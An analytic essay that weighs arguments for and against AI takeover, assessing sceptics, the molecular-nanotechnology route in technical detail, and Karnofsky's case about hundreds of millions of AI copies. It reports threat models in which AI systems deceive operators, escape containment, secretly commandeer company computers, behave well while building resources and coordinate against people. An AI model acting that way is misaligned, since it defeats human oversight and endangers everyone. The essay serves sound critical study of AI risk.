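Marc Andreessen makes one of the bluntest cases against AI risk. Koçak and colleagues used language models to reconstruct it from his interview on the Lex Fridman podcast, so the wording is not his. In this version, he argues that claims of existential risk are religious speculation rather than science, because they offer no testable hypotheses or predictive models and nothing could prove them wrong. He says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that there is none. He also sees a contradiction in an AI that is capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule can derail it.

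The supposed contradiction between being very intelligent and having bad goals is the weakest part of the objection. A chess program accidentally programmed to lose could be very good at losing, and an AI might likewise be very good at reaching bad goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a better objection from a newspaper interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and explains that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Anyone assessing the prediction can examine that reason, and should give it more attention than the words "very unlikely".

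Andreessen's complaint about testing is much stronger. A forecast can be well supported even if nobody can test it directly. Astronomers can't wait five billion years or so to see the Sun swell into a red giant, but they have observed other stars at every stage, and their theory fits what they see. Nobody has a similarly well-tested theory of superintelligence. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is 99% sure of a takeover, but the sceptics have no such theory either, so it doesn't justify being 99% sure that there won't be one.

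Parts of the case for takeover can be tested. According to the same reconstruction, Yudkowsky says the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get round security measures. People can look for these abilities in weaker systems.

The demand for extraordinary proof follows from the rule for updating odds. To raise a claim's probability from one in a thousand to one half, a listener needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a thousand. Three independent observations with likelihood ratios of 10 each would be enough, because the ratios multiply. Reports from three people repeating the same blog post can't be multiplied this way because they aren't independent.

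However, the maxim doesn't determine which claims count as extraordinary, and that choice largely decides the argument before either side produces any evidence. Andreessen needs the premise that destruction by AI is an extraordinary claim, which the models labelled as unstated. Such destruction is extraordinary in the sense that it has never happened, but someone might also find it extraordinary that people should keep control for ever over machines that think far better than they do.

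Williams does more to defend a low starting point. His "default scepticism" starts from the observation that crazy things rarely happen. He thinks people who expect superintelligence soon need very good evidence, because they are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. He breaks their view into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives.

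Williams also limits his scepticism. He knows of no conclusive argument for it, so sceptics have to allow that the other side may be right, and he thinks this possibility should affect what societies decide. He refuses to assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy. He thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of the change but not its direction.

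Because of that last limit, the low starting probability applies mainly to predictions of takeover in the near future. Someone might cut her estimate of a takeover by 2030 from 10% to 1% because such large changes don't usually happen so fast, but she would have much less reason to cut her estimate for 2100. Also, none of Williams's three claims is about takeover, so a person could accept all of them and still expect the machines to follow instructions.

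In a discussion of *the basic argument for ai safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argues that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so the starting probability for any particular decade should be far below 1% until there is evidence. This would be reasonable if the decades were alike, but the 1320s had no computers, while companies are now spending heavily to build superintelligence and their systems are proving famous theorems. The commenter's claim that there is little or no evidence that superintelligence is possible in the near future is now much harder to defend than the arithmetic.

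*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) comes close to reversing the maxim, arguing that when a possible harm is enormous, a modest case is enough to make it worth attention, and anyone who dismisses it must meet a very high standard. The essay criticises an editorial in *Nature* for failing to meet that standard. This doesn't really conflict with the demand for extraordinary evidence, because high stakes can justify precautions against an improbable harm without making it more probable. People buy fire insurance, for example, without believing that their house will burn down.

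The objection that talk of takeover is a distraction is also about consequences. In the version Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct from the popular press, such talk encourages hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and draws attention away from the harm AI does today. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if the objection were fair, it would show only that discussing takeover does harm, not that takeover is unlikely.

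### Hattiangadi's argument from ignorance

Anandi Hattiangadi goes further than Williams. In a video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, she argues that there is no rational basis for concern that AI will become smarter than people. Predictions that it will do so by 2030 rely on machines building machines smarter than themselves. She says nobody can state exactly what operations this would take, because nobody knows how to build something smarter than a human. If they did, they would have built it already. She concludes that the prediction is pure speculation and that every story of doom depends on it.

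Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that Hattiangadi's argument would apply equally to every future technology, because the only fact she uses about superhuman AI is that it doesn't exist yet. Economists would then have no rational basis for forecasting growth, since they expect much of it to come from technology that nobody has invented. Häggström also finds her conclusion ambiguous. She may mean that superhuman AI by 2030 is very improbable, or that people should ignore it however probable it is, and he thinks her argument fails either way.

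He is right about the argument as she states it. Her argument also goes from a doubt about 2030 to a conclusion with no date. And it assumes that people can't build a thing without knowing what operations it will carry out, which is false of existing AI. The programmers of AlphaGo Zero could not have written down how to beat a Go champion, but they built a system that learned to do it.

A more modest version of the argument still holds, which is that if nobody can describe how a technology would work, nobody should be very confident about when it will arrive. Häggström quotes the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb on a Stone Age thinker asked to predict the future. The thinker would have to foresee the wheel, and if he could, he would be well on the way to building one. Häggström likes the passage as a call for humility but objects to using it as a reason to stop worrying. On Hattiangadi's question,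 he would rather people read the technical research on whether AI can speed up its own development, which is partly speculative but has some evidence behind it.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Häggström's main example comes from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that an atomic bomb might be possible. Häggström says that by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified and the letter had no rational basis.

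This is a little unfair to Hattiangadi. By the time of the letter, chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, and Szilard and others had found that this released the neutrons a chain reaction needs. They couldn't yet build a bomb, but they could say roughly how one would work. In 1933 Szilard had only the idea, and he spent years failing to find an element that would sustain a chain reaction. A sceptic could say that AI forecasters today are where Szilard was in 1933, and that concern about a bomb should have waited for the experiments.

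Rutherford had a reason for dismissing atomic power. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing particles such as protons at them. Most of the particles missed, so the method used far more energy than it yielded. He was right about this method, but he wrongly concluded that no other method would work. Critics of AI takeover predictions make the same mistake if they refute one account of how a takeover could happen and then dismiss the possibility altogether.

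But the example is famous partly because Rutherford was wrong, and correct dismissals are rarely remembered. In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Many physicists found this absurd, and they were right. Other laboratories tried to reproduce the result and failed.

Confident forecasts of strange new technology have also failed. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better at the job within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021.

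Rutherford wrongly dismissed a real technology and the experts in the other cases wrongly promised one, but these examples don't show how often experts make either mistake. Someone who answers every doubt about takeover by citing Rutherford is choosing a memorable failure, as Nate Silver's critics do when they bring up Trump's nomination. Simon's forecast is also a less clear example, because he was wrong about the date but may have been right about the direction.

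### When an intuition deserves trust

Philosophers disagree about whether intuitions count as evidence, but even those who think they do offer little support for relying on intuitions about AI takeover. George Bealer, one of the firmest defenders, argues for what he calls rational intuitions, such as the sense that a statement and its denial can't both be true. He distinguishes these from physical intuitions, such as the sense that a house will fall if somebody digs away its foundations. A feeling about AI takeover is much more like the intuition about the house, which people have because they have seen things fall.

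Robert Cummins, in *Reflections on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998), compares intuition to a scientific instrument, which people should trust only after checking it against something else. Galileo's contemporaries could point his telescope at a distant building and then walk over to see whether the image was correct. That gave them some reason to believe what the telescope showed of the Moon. Nobody can check feelings about superintelligence this way, because nobody has had such a feeling and then seen whether it was right.

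In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed for years about expert judgement, concluded that a person's intuition is trustworthy when the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the person has had plenty of practice with good feedback. Experienced fire commanders and nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead generally don't. An AI engineer may well have a good sense of how the next model will perform, because she has seen many models and their results, but she has had no practice at judging takeovers.

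Doubts about the reliability of intuition count equally against the sense that AI takeover is absurd and the sense that it is plausible. Supporters of the takeover forecast sometimes tell sceptics that human intuition is useless for thinking about superintelligence. If they are right, they can't also ask people to accept a gradual handover of power because it sounds realistic. People have often seen companies automate work to cut costs, so their intuition about that part of the story is worth something. But nobody has seen people find that they can't take the work back from machines, so intuition is a weaker guide to that part.

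### A rule for the judge

A judge who has no time to examine a claim can let how absurd or plausible it sounds shift her estimate a little. Without measurements of how well that feeling separates true claims from false ones, she should probably at most halve the odds for a claim that sounds absurd or double them for one that sounds right. That would move an estimate of 10% to about 5% or 18%. If she started with a low estimate because the claim sounded absurd, she shouldn't lower it again for the same reason. If she knows that the speaker picked the story for its effect on her, she should hardly raise her estimate when it sounds right.

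When she does have time, she should ask what the claim conflicts with. A machine that produces energy from nothing sounds absurd, and it would also break a law that physicists have tested for well over a century. She can reject the claim because of that law; the feeling of absurdity was useful because it prompted her to check. If the claim conflicts only with what she is used to, she should set the feeling aside and examine the steps of the argument.

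The feeling is more useful if it comes back at a particular step. Suppose she finds it ridiculous that an AI could design microscopic machines that copy themselves. She might doubt that such machines are physically possible, that an AI could design them without years of experiments, or that it could get anyone to make the first one. Each doubt calls for different evidence, so she needs to know which one she has before she can tell what would answer it.

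## Checking a route that sounds incredible: the case of molecular machines

The takeover route that listeners find hardest to believe is also one that scientists have argued about in technical detail for decades. In it, a superintelligence designs machines the size of bacteria that copy themselves, and people have no defence against them. The technology is usually called *molecular nanotechnology*, meaning proposed machines that build things by placing individual molecules or atoms. Someone who finds the idea absurd may be doubting any of four claims:

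1. Self-copying molecular machines are physically possible.
2. Machines much better than biology's are possible.
3. An AI could design them.
4. It could do so quickly, with few experiments.

There is overwhelming evidence for the first claim but little for the last, so a single judgment about "nanotechnology" will be wrong about at least one of them.

### Yudkowsky's lower bound

Yudkowsky gave his best-known version in *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. In this version, an AI designs crude molecular machinery and gets people to make it without their knowing who they are working for. That machinery builds a tougher second generation, which copies itself and spreads until the AI can defeat everybody at once.

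He called this his "lower-bound model", meaning that an AI could do at least this well, not that it would choose this plan. He picked the example because engineers had already calculated the minimum such machines should be able to do. The main source of those calculations is *Nanosystems* (1992), a book by the engineer Eric Drexler.

Yudkowsky's lower bound supports his forecast only if an AI really could build the machines. A homeowner reasons the same way when she says that a burglar could at least get in through the kitchen window. She isn't predicting that a burglar would choose that route, but if the window has bars, she needs to find another weak point to keep calling the house easy to enter.

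Readers have disagreed about how much confidence in the forecast should fall if the molecular-machine route couldn't work. Some think it shouldn't fall at all, because a superintelligence would find another way. Others reply that Yudkowsky had used this example for years because he thought it the clearest, so its failure should lower everyone's confidence at least a little. The second group is right, because although losing one route out of ten makes little difference to the total probability, losing the one an advocate thought most solid is also a reason to doubt his judgement of the other nine.

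### What algae and ribosomes prove

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They grant that microscopic factories that run on sunlight and copy themselves may seem to "strain credulity", but they answer that the world is already full of them. Algae are microscopic and live on sunlight, and many strains double their numbers every ten to twenty hours.

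Every alga also contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build by following instructions. A ribosome reads a strand of messenger RNA and strings together amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the order the strand specifies. Porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria all have ribosomes of nearly the same design. A ribosome can make only protein, but some proteins make other materials, such as bone.

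Algae and ribosomes settle the first claim because they are an *existence proof*, an actual example showing that a thing of that kind is physically possible. Self-copying molecular machines therefore don't belong in the same class as perpetual motion.

The proof doesn't establish the second claim without further premises, because algae work in water, are made largely of soft materials, and are eaten by other creatures. Photosynthesising microbes took hundreds of millions of years to fill the atmosphere with oxygen. An artificial alga no better than a natural one would be a poor means of takeover, so the route needs machines that greatly outperform biology. The existence of algae also doesn't show that anyone could design such machines, since algae evolved by trial and error over billions of years.

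### Doing better than evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer the further premises. They argue that evolution is a poor engineer and has left most possible designs untried. It is slow, for one thing. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and in a population of 100,000 it takes 768 generations on average to do so. (They give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but their own formula yields 921. The slip makes no difference to the argument.)

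Evolution also has to start from what already exists. The nerve that links a giraffe's brain to its voice box runs down the neck, loops round the main artery from the heart and comes back up, because giraffes inherited the route from fish, in which it was direct. Evolution rarely finds designs that are useless until several parts are in place. If five genes are each present in a tenth of a population, only one animal in 100,000 will carry all five. Freely rotating wheels have evolved just three times, as far as anyone knows, and all three are parts of molecular machines.

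Engineers don't have these handicaps. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much cargo as the strongest birds, at more than ten times the speed, which is good evidence that designers can beat biology at a chosen task. But this route depends most on self-replication, and biology is still far ahead at that. Nobody has built a machine of any size that gathers its own raw materials and makes a complete copy of itself.

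Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on calculations about devices that don't exist yet. In 1998 the researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell on paper, essentially a microscopic tank of very hard material filled with compressed oxygen. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might well fail, but they think some design would come close to that performance. The physicist Richard Feynman used the same kind of argument in a 1959 lecture. He reasoned from DNA that people could store information in far less space than they did then, and computer chips have since mostly confirmed this.

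Feynman's lecture as a whole is less encouraging. He also imagined factories that would build smaller factories, and so on down to machines that work with single atoms. Nobody has built that chain in the 67 years since. Both of his ideas were consistent with physical law, but only one has been built, so a calculation that breaks no physical law shows only that a device may be possible.

### How weak is protein?

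Yudkowsky's favourite reason for expecting better machines is that biology uses flimsy material. For more than fifteen years he has told audiences that weak forces, much like static cling, hold proteins together, while an engineer could use *covalent* bonds, the strong kind that join the carbon atoms in diamond.

In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale objected that the contrast is false. A protein is a long chain whose links are all joined by covalent bonds. Weaker forces only keep the chain folded, and the most important of these are mostly not the ones Yudkowsky named. In some proteins, covalent bonds also help hold the folds in place. Breaking a covalent bond typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, while a hydrogen bond takes about ten and the van der Waals forces that Yudkowsky compared to static cling take four or less.

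Yudkowsky replied that a structure fails at its weakest joint. Steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape, so the strong bonds along the chain don't make the protein strong. He did withdraw a phrasing that wrongly implied that biology doesn't use strong bonds, and the 2025 supplement mentions the covalent backbone along with bone and wood. A protein engineer who joined the discussion thought the static-cling picture was wrong as chemistry but a fair guide to how proteins behave. An organic chemist pointed out that many weak bonds side by side can hold better than one strong bond.

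By the end, both sides agreed that diamond is harder than flesh but still disagreed about whether hardness makes a better machine. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, often work by flexing around molecules, holding them lightly and then releasing them. A rigid machine that bonds strongly to whatever it touches may be unable to release it. Diamond also shatters under a hammer. The weakness of protein is therefore better evidence that stronger materials exist, which nobody doubted, than that self-copying machines could use them.

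### Drexler against Smalley

Twenty years earlier, Drexler had the same argument with Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) presented their four letters in a chemists' magazine. Smalley had argued that a machine could not place atoms one at a time, because its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. He said that his machines, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need them, and would bring whole molecules together in exactly the right position.

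Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. Known enzymes work only in water, and biology can't make a silicon crystal or steel. Drexler's machines would either have the same limits, if they were like enzymes, or need a kind of chemistry that nobody had worked out. Drexler replied that his factories would use only conveyors and positioning devices, without enzymes or water. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

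Smalley's dilemma exposes a gap in the existence proof. Ribosomes are good evidence for machines that resemble ribosomes, but Drexler wanted dry machines that build with hard materials, and no living thing contains such a machine. But Smalley went too far when he treated Drexler's failure to supply a working plan as an admission that no plan could work. An engineer in 1850 could not have supplied a working plan for an aeroplane either. Smalley also feared that frightening stories would reduce public support for the field, and he ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children, which has no bearing on the chemistry.

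No later review has settled the matter. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a short survey by a charity evaluator, found no scientific consensus on whether Drexler's factories are possible even in principle. A report by the US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific error in his calculations but concluded that nobody could yet predict how well the factories would perform. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence that they were possible. Most of the specialists GiveWell interviewed thought some form of the technology plausible, but one doubted that engineers could get from soft, protein-like machines to hard ones, a step that Yudkowsky's route requires.

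### What happened when people tried

The physicist who objected to the claims about protein had earlier looked into what became of attempts to build such machines. In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle began working together to build a molecular factory out of diamond-like material. They expected to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

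Their first task was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. A tool this small has to bond chemically with the atoms to hold them, then break the bond to release them. The physicist compares this to laying bricks with your hand glued to each one. In an early simulation, the tool pulled the atoms back up four times out of five, and an alternative version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time, which the physicist found hard to believe. The simulations also showed that two tools would fuse if they touched.

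Only one team tried the experiment. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had first been a critic of the idea, spent ten months working with diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. Without a clear image, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. His team moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and managed to flip a tiny switch on the silicon surface by mechanical force. The collaboration seems to have faded out in the early 2010s.

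Work on related problems has gone better. In 1990, IBM researchers slid xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's initials. A British team later made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and puts it down, and researchers have used robots folded from DNA against tumours in mice. But according to Moriarty, as of 2023 nobody had used a probe to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure from single atoms. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that factories of Drexler's kind would arrive by 2010, while Moriarty guessed that they were at least sixty years away at the current pace, if they ever came.

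Ten months of work in one laboratory, on one unusually awkward material, is weak evidence that such factories are impossible. The physicist says so too, and notes that there are many other materials to try. The episode is stronger evidence that theorists can miss problems that testing reveals. Competent theorists spent years on the shape of the tool, but the project stalled because nobody could get a clear picture of the surface, a problem their calculations hadn't dealt with.

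### How much could an AI do by thinking?

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the least support for the fourth claim. They describe the engineering as "mostly like a cognitive challenge", meaning one that thinking can solve, and don't expect the testing to take very long. They call this their best guess.

A hypothetical project might take human scientists twenty years, ten spent thinking and ten waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten thousand times faster, the speed MIRI has in mind, would do the thinking in about nine hours and then wait ten years. To finish sooner, it would have to need fewer experiments or run more of them at once. Either may be achievable, but not through faster thinking alone. If the AI needed a tenth as many experiments and ran them ten at a time, the wait would shrink to about five weeks.

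An AI would probably struggle to replace the experiments with simulation. The equations that govern atoms are well known, but nobody can solve them exactly except for very small systems. Physicists use approximations instead, and a good one can take a supercomputer days or weeks to compute. A simulation also includes only the problems that somebody thought to put into it, so it would miss one like a colleague contaminating the samples.

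Yudkowsky has a good answer to the objection about computing power. Critics used to tell him that even a superintelligence would need computers the size of planets to work out how proteins fold. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins on ordinary hardware. It had learned patterns that made it unnecessary to solve the physical equations, and a superintelligence might find similar shortcuts for other materials.

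AlphaFold 2, however, learned from some 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over about half a century and put in a public database. No comparable record exists for machines that build with diamond or metal atom by atom, because hardly anybody has built anything that way. An AI would have to produce much of that record itself by experiment.

Readers of the physicist's critique also objected that he had examined what human researchers could do, not what a superintelligence could. The objection is fair, because he deliberately looked only about a decade ahead and assumed no intelligence explosion. Another reader then asked what could count as evidence that a superintelligence couldn't do something, apart from the practical difficulties people have had in trying it. One answer was an argument from physics, such as a proof that the machines would need more energy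 than they could store. A proof that the design work would take an impossibly large computation might count too, though it would be hard to give. Requiring either kind of proof is too strict a standard for judging the fourth claim. If no law of physics forbids something, that is a reason to think somebody could eventually do it, but we can't infer from it how many experiments it would take.

One AI safety researcher imagined ten thousand of the best engineers and scientists, with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and practically no useful experiments. He gave them perhaps a 40% chance of working out how to build molecular machines. MIRI's sped-up "small nation" of scientists, if it had a million members, would need a thousand years to match those ten trillion person-years of thought. The researcher expects a superintelligence to think better as well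 as faster, so it could need much less time. But his estimate gives little support for being sure that an early superintelligence could do the job in months without a laboratory.

### AI protein design in 2026

AI systems can now design parts for the soft, biological kind of molecular machine. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists had previously relied on specialised models for this. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (about 11%) bound to their target, with at least one success for every target. These figures come from a Chinese technology news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). It adds that specialised models supplied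 the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, and that the original paper on the specialised design program RFdiffusion reported a 19% success rate.

A second round involved the easier task of redesigning parts of proteins that already worked. About 70% of the redesigned binding loops of one kind of antibody still bound, as did 66% of altered fragments from five antibody drugs. The gap between these rates and 11% suggests how much it helps to start from a protein that evolution or a drug company has already tested.

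Specialised models are also improving. Biohub, a research organisation, reports that scientists used one of its models to design binders for five targets in cancer and immunology, with a computer search that took days. *RFD4-Proteina*, a model from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA, can design enzymes, which is harder than designing binders because an enzyme has to carry out a reaction as well as bind to something.

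All this is real evidence for the third claim. AI has now designed working molecular parts that evolution had never produced, something a sceptic could have doubted ten years ago. The evidence also weakens the suspicion that an AI would struggle to get anyone to make its designs, since OpenAI openly had a protein company test some.

But a protein that binds is much simpler than a factory. It only needs a shape that fits another shape, while a molecular machine must also move in a controlled way and use energy to do it. A self-copying system needs many such machines to make one another, in the right amounts and without too many errors. Yudkowsky's route then requires this system to build a second one out of harder materials, for which the protein database is little help. The new results would be quite likely even if the later steps could not be achieved, so they are only weak evidence for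 the whole chain, with a likelihood ratio not much above 1.

The 11% figure is more useful for judging the need for experiments. If a device had five new parts, each with an 11% chance of working, the chance that all five worked at the first attempt would be about one in 60,000. If the designer could test twenty versions of each part, the chance of finding at least one working version of every part would rise to about 60%. A laboratory could run those hundred tests side by side. So testing need not take decades for a device this simple, but at present success depends mostly on it. The calculation also assumes that parts which work alone will work together, and engineers often find that they don't. The fourth claim will deserve a higher probability when AI designs for whole systems work on the first or second try.

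### A probability for each claim

A judge who has followed the argument this far might give figures like these. Each applies only if superintelligence exists and the claims above it in the table are true.

| Claim | Main support | Main doubt | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying molecular machines are possible | Algae and ribosomes | None | Over 99% |
| Much better ones than biology's are possible | Evolution's limits; Drexler's calculations | Nobody has built a dry, hard version of any part of the process | 60% |
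| A superintelligence could design them | AlphaFold 2; protein design in 2026 | Little data outside biology | 80% |
| It could do so within about a year, with few experiments | Speed of thought; tests run side by side | Theorists missed what the laboratory revealed | 20% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a little under 10%. The figures are guesses, and the fourth matters most because informed people disagree about it most widely. Raising it from 5% to 60% raises the probability of the whole chain from about 2% to about 28%.

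Even a high probability that a superintelligence could use this route would not make a takeover equally likely, because the superintelligence would also have to want to use it. A low probability would not make the other routes less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to their book, whose story assumes no such machines. They also think a superintelligence would probably have technology at least as powerful. How likely the machines are doesn't settle whether a speaker should mention them to an audience.

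The table also helps a judge see which claim a debater has addressed. A supporter who answers every doubt by citing algae has defended only the claim in the first row, which hardly anyone disputes. A critic who points out that nobody could place two carbon atoms on a diamond has given a reason to lower confidence somewhat in the second claim and more in the fourth, but not in the first.

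## Choosing which route to argue from

Suppose a speaker expects AI to take over using molecular machines but knows that her audience will find them ridiculous. She can argue for the machines anyway, argue from a more ordinary route without mentioning them, or argue from the ordinary route and admit that she believes in the machines too. People who warn about AI have disagreed about this choice since at least 2013.

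### leplen's complaint

That year a user called leplen posted *For FAI* (leplen, 2013) on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. FAI stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for people. The writer was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science and already believed that an AI smarter than people could take control of the Earth. But leplen objected to an example that writers on the site kept using, in which AIs quickly build molecular machines, and wrote that reading about it "sets off every crackpot alarm I have".

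In leplen's view, the machines were unnecessary because an AI only a little cleverer and more determined than a typical human leader could win by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing its enemies. The machines also made the cause less credible. They made leplen nervous about showing the material to colleagues, and leplen would have dismissed the whole subject as science fiction if they had come up before the site's other essays had earned some trust. Physicists are good at noticing when an explanation skips the physics, and leplen thought the cause needed people like them.

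The discussion that followed unintentionally supplied another reason. The post was about whether the machines were good publicity, but most of the long thread was about whether they would work. Commenters argued about whether anyone could send instructions to a microscopic factory through a loudspeaker. One calculated that a mining robot the size of a Greyhound bus, copying itself once a week, would cover the planet in 44 weeks. Another raised the possibility that an AI could make an ordinary hard drive build technology on the scale of single protons, which leplen considered much less likely than unicorns. Within days leplen regretted that everyone had got stuck on a subject the post wasn't about.

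Some replies did address the choice of example. One commenter objected that people mentioned the machines because they thought an AI would probably build them, not for effect. Another said that an AI might use any of a dozen powerful technologies, so at least one would probably work. The second reply is a reasonable defence of the claim about the outcome, but it does little to justify the example, because if any of a dozen technologies would do, the speaker might as well pick one that her audience can believe in.

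Yudkowsky answered the doubts about physics by pointing to Drexler's *Nanosystems*. When leplen replied that this might settle the matter for him but not for his audience, Yudkowsky objected to a pattern in which somebody says that a claim has no support, hears that it has plenty, and then says that it's bad publicity anyway. He wanted the critic to say "oops" before changing the subject. He's right that a critic who keeps changing the complaint can never lose. But leplen had asked about publicity in the post's title, and didn't accept that one controversial book was plenty of support. The post did invite the confusion, though, by also making an argument about chemistry, which compared building molecular machines to making Lego models by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded.

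### Persuading people and finding out

A commenter who arrived a few days later tried to untangle this by asking whether the aim was to persuade people or to find out the truth, and whether leplen's doubts about the machines were right or wrong. That gives four cases:

| | leplen's doubts are right | leplen's doubts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim: to persuade** | Drop the machines, which put people off for nothing | Dropping them does no harm if the same precautions work either way, but may do harm if the machines call for different ones |
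| **Aim: to find out** | Show where Drexler's calculations go wrong, so that believers can correct themselves | The group is talking itself out of a real danger because the danger is embarrassing |

Most of leplen's post belongs in the top left. The commenter worried mainly about the bottom row, where one reader's discomfort is hardly evidence of anything. A person's alarm at the word "nanobots" may help a campaigner predict how similar people will react, but it doesn't help a chemist judge whether the machines would work.

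The top right case matters most to a debater because it gives her a reason other than persuasion to mention an embarrassing route. If an AI could order the parts for molecular machines from commercial laboratories, screening those orders would be an important precaution, but an audience that had only heard about rigged elections would see no reason to pay for it.

The table makes the choice look starker than it is. The commenter described the persuading side as one where people may say false things for a good cause. But leplen had suggested only that speakers start with whichever of their own beliefs need the least argument, as teachers often do.

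Others in the thread defended something closer to the harsh version. One commenter liked the machines as a teaching tool because citing them quickly answers listeners who say that a computer will always need people and so will never kill them. Somebody replied that bad arguments were unnecessary when there were so many good ones. The answer was that the good ones take longer to explain, and "we're trying to save the world". If a listener objected that the machines might be impossible, the speaker could ask, "Are you prepared to bet the human species on that?" and then say that it didn't matter because there was a more sophisticated argument.

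This is bad advice even for someone who only wants to persuade. The question about betting the species would work equally well for any catastrophe nobody has disproved. And a listener who changed her mind because of the machines, then heard that they didn't matter, would have good reason to return to her earlier view.

Nobody in the thread had tested any of this on an audience. The only evidence was leplen's own reaction on one side and, on the other, an impression that most people respond well to the machines. Both may be right, since a chemist and a science-fiction fan will react differently to the same example.

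### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky made the kind of argument leplen had asked for. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022), he noted that many people find the idea of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild", and he tried to make it feel more serious. He briefly described the usual case, in which a superintelligence invents new weapons, hacks computers everywhere and manipulates people. Then he set superintelligence aside and asked what would happen if AI systems were only about as capable as people but there were very many of them.

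The argument depends on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. If developing it takes as much as running one copy for 300 million years, the same computing power can run 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky used a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra to estimate the actual ratio. He assumed that around 2036 somebody would build a system that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. On those assumptions, the developer could immediately run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

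That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He asked readers to imagine an equally large and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thought we should worry about them, and therefore about the AIs too.

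He made these assumptions in 2022, and the number of copies depends heavily on them. Developers have since built models that give better answers when they run for longer on a question, which takes more computing power. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as he assumed, there would be several million copies instead of several hundred million. By his comparison, that would still be more than the US armed forces, but no longer close to the size of the world's workforce.

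Karnofsky agreed that people's ability to switch off the computers would make things harder for the AIs, but he didn't find this very comforting. The AIs might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing useful work while using them for something else. Once they had somewhere safe, they could build up money and weapons until attacking them no longer looked worthwhile. In the meantime most of them would behave well, much as people planning a revolution avoid small uprisings that are bound to fail. He expected some warning signs but doubted people would act on them in time.

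Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no one group could defeat everybody else. Karnofsky replied that this wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to work together against people. His essay is weak here because it asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reason for later essays. A sceptic who finds superintelligence incredible may find that supposition no easier to believe. Copies of one system would at least share whatever goals it had, so coordination among them is easier to believe than coordination among 300 million strangers, but coordination between rival companies' systems needs a separate argument.

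Still, the essay is a good model for a debater. A listener can look up what computing power costs and question each step without knowing any chemistry. Karnofsky also mentions the more extreme argument, in which superintelligence invents new weapons, and says he doesn't think the danger depends on it, so readers shouldn't feel tricked if they hear that argument later.

### The Sable story

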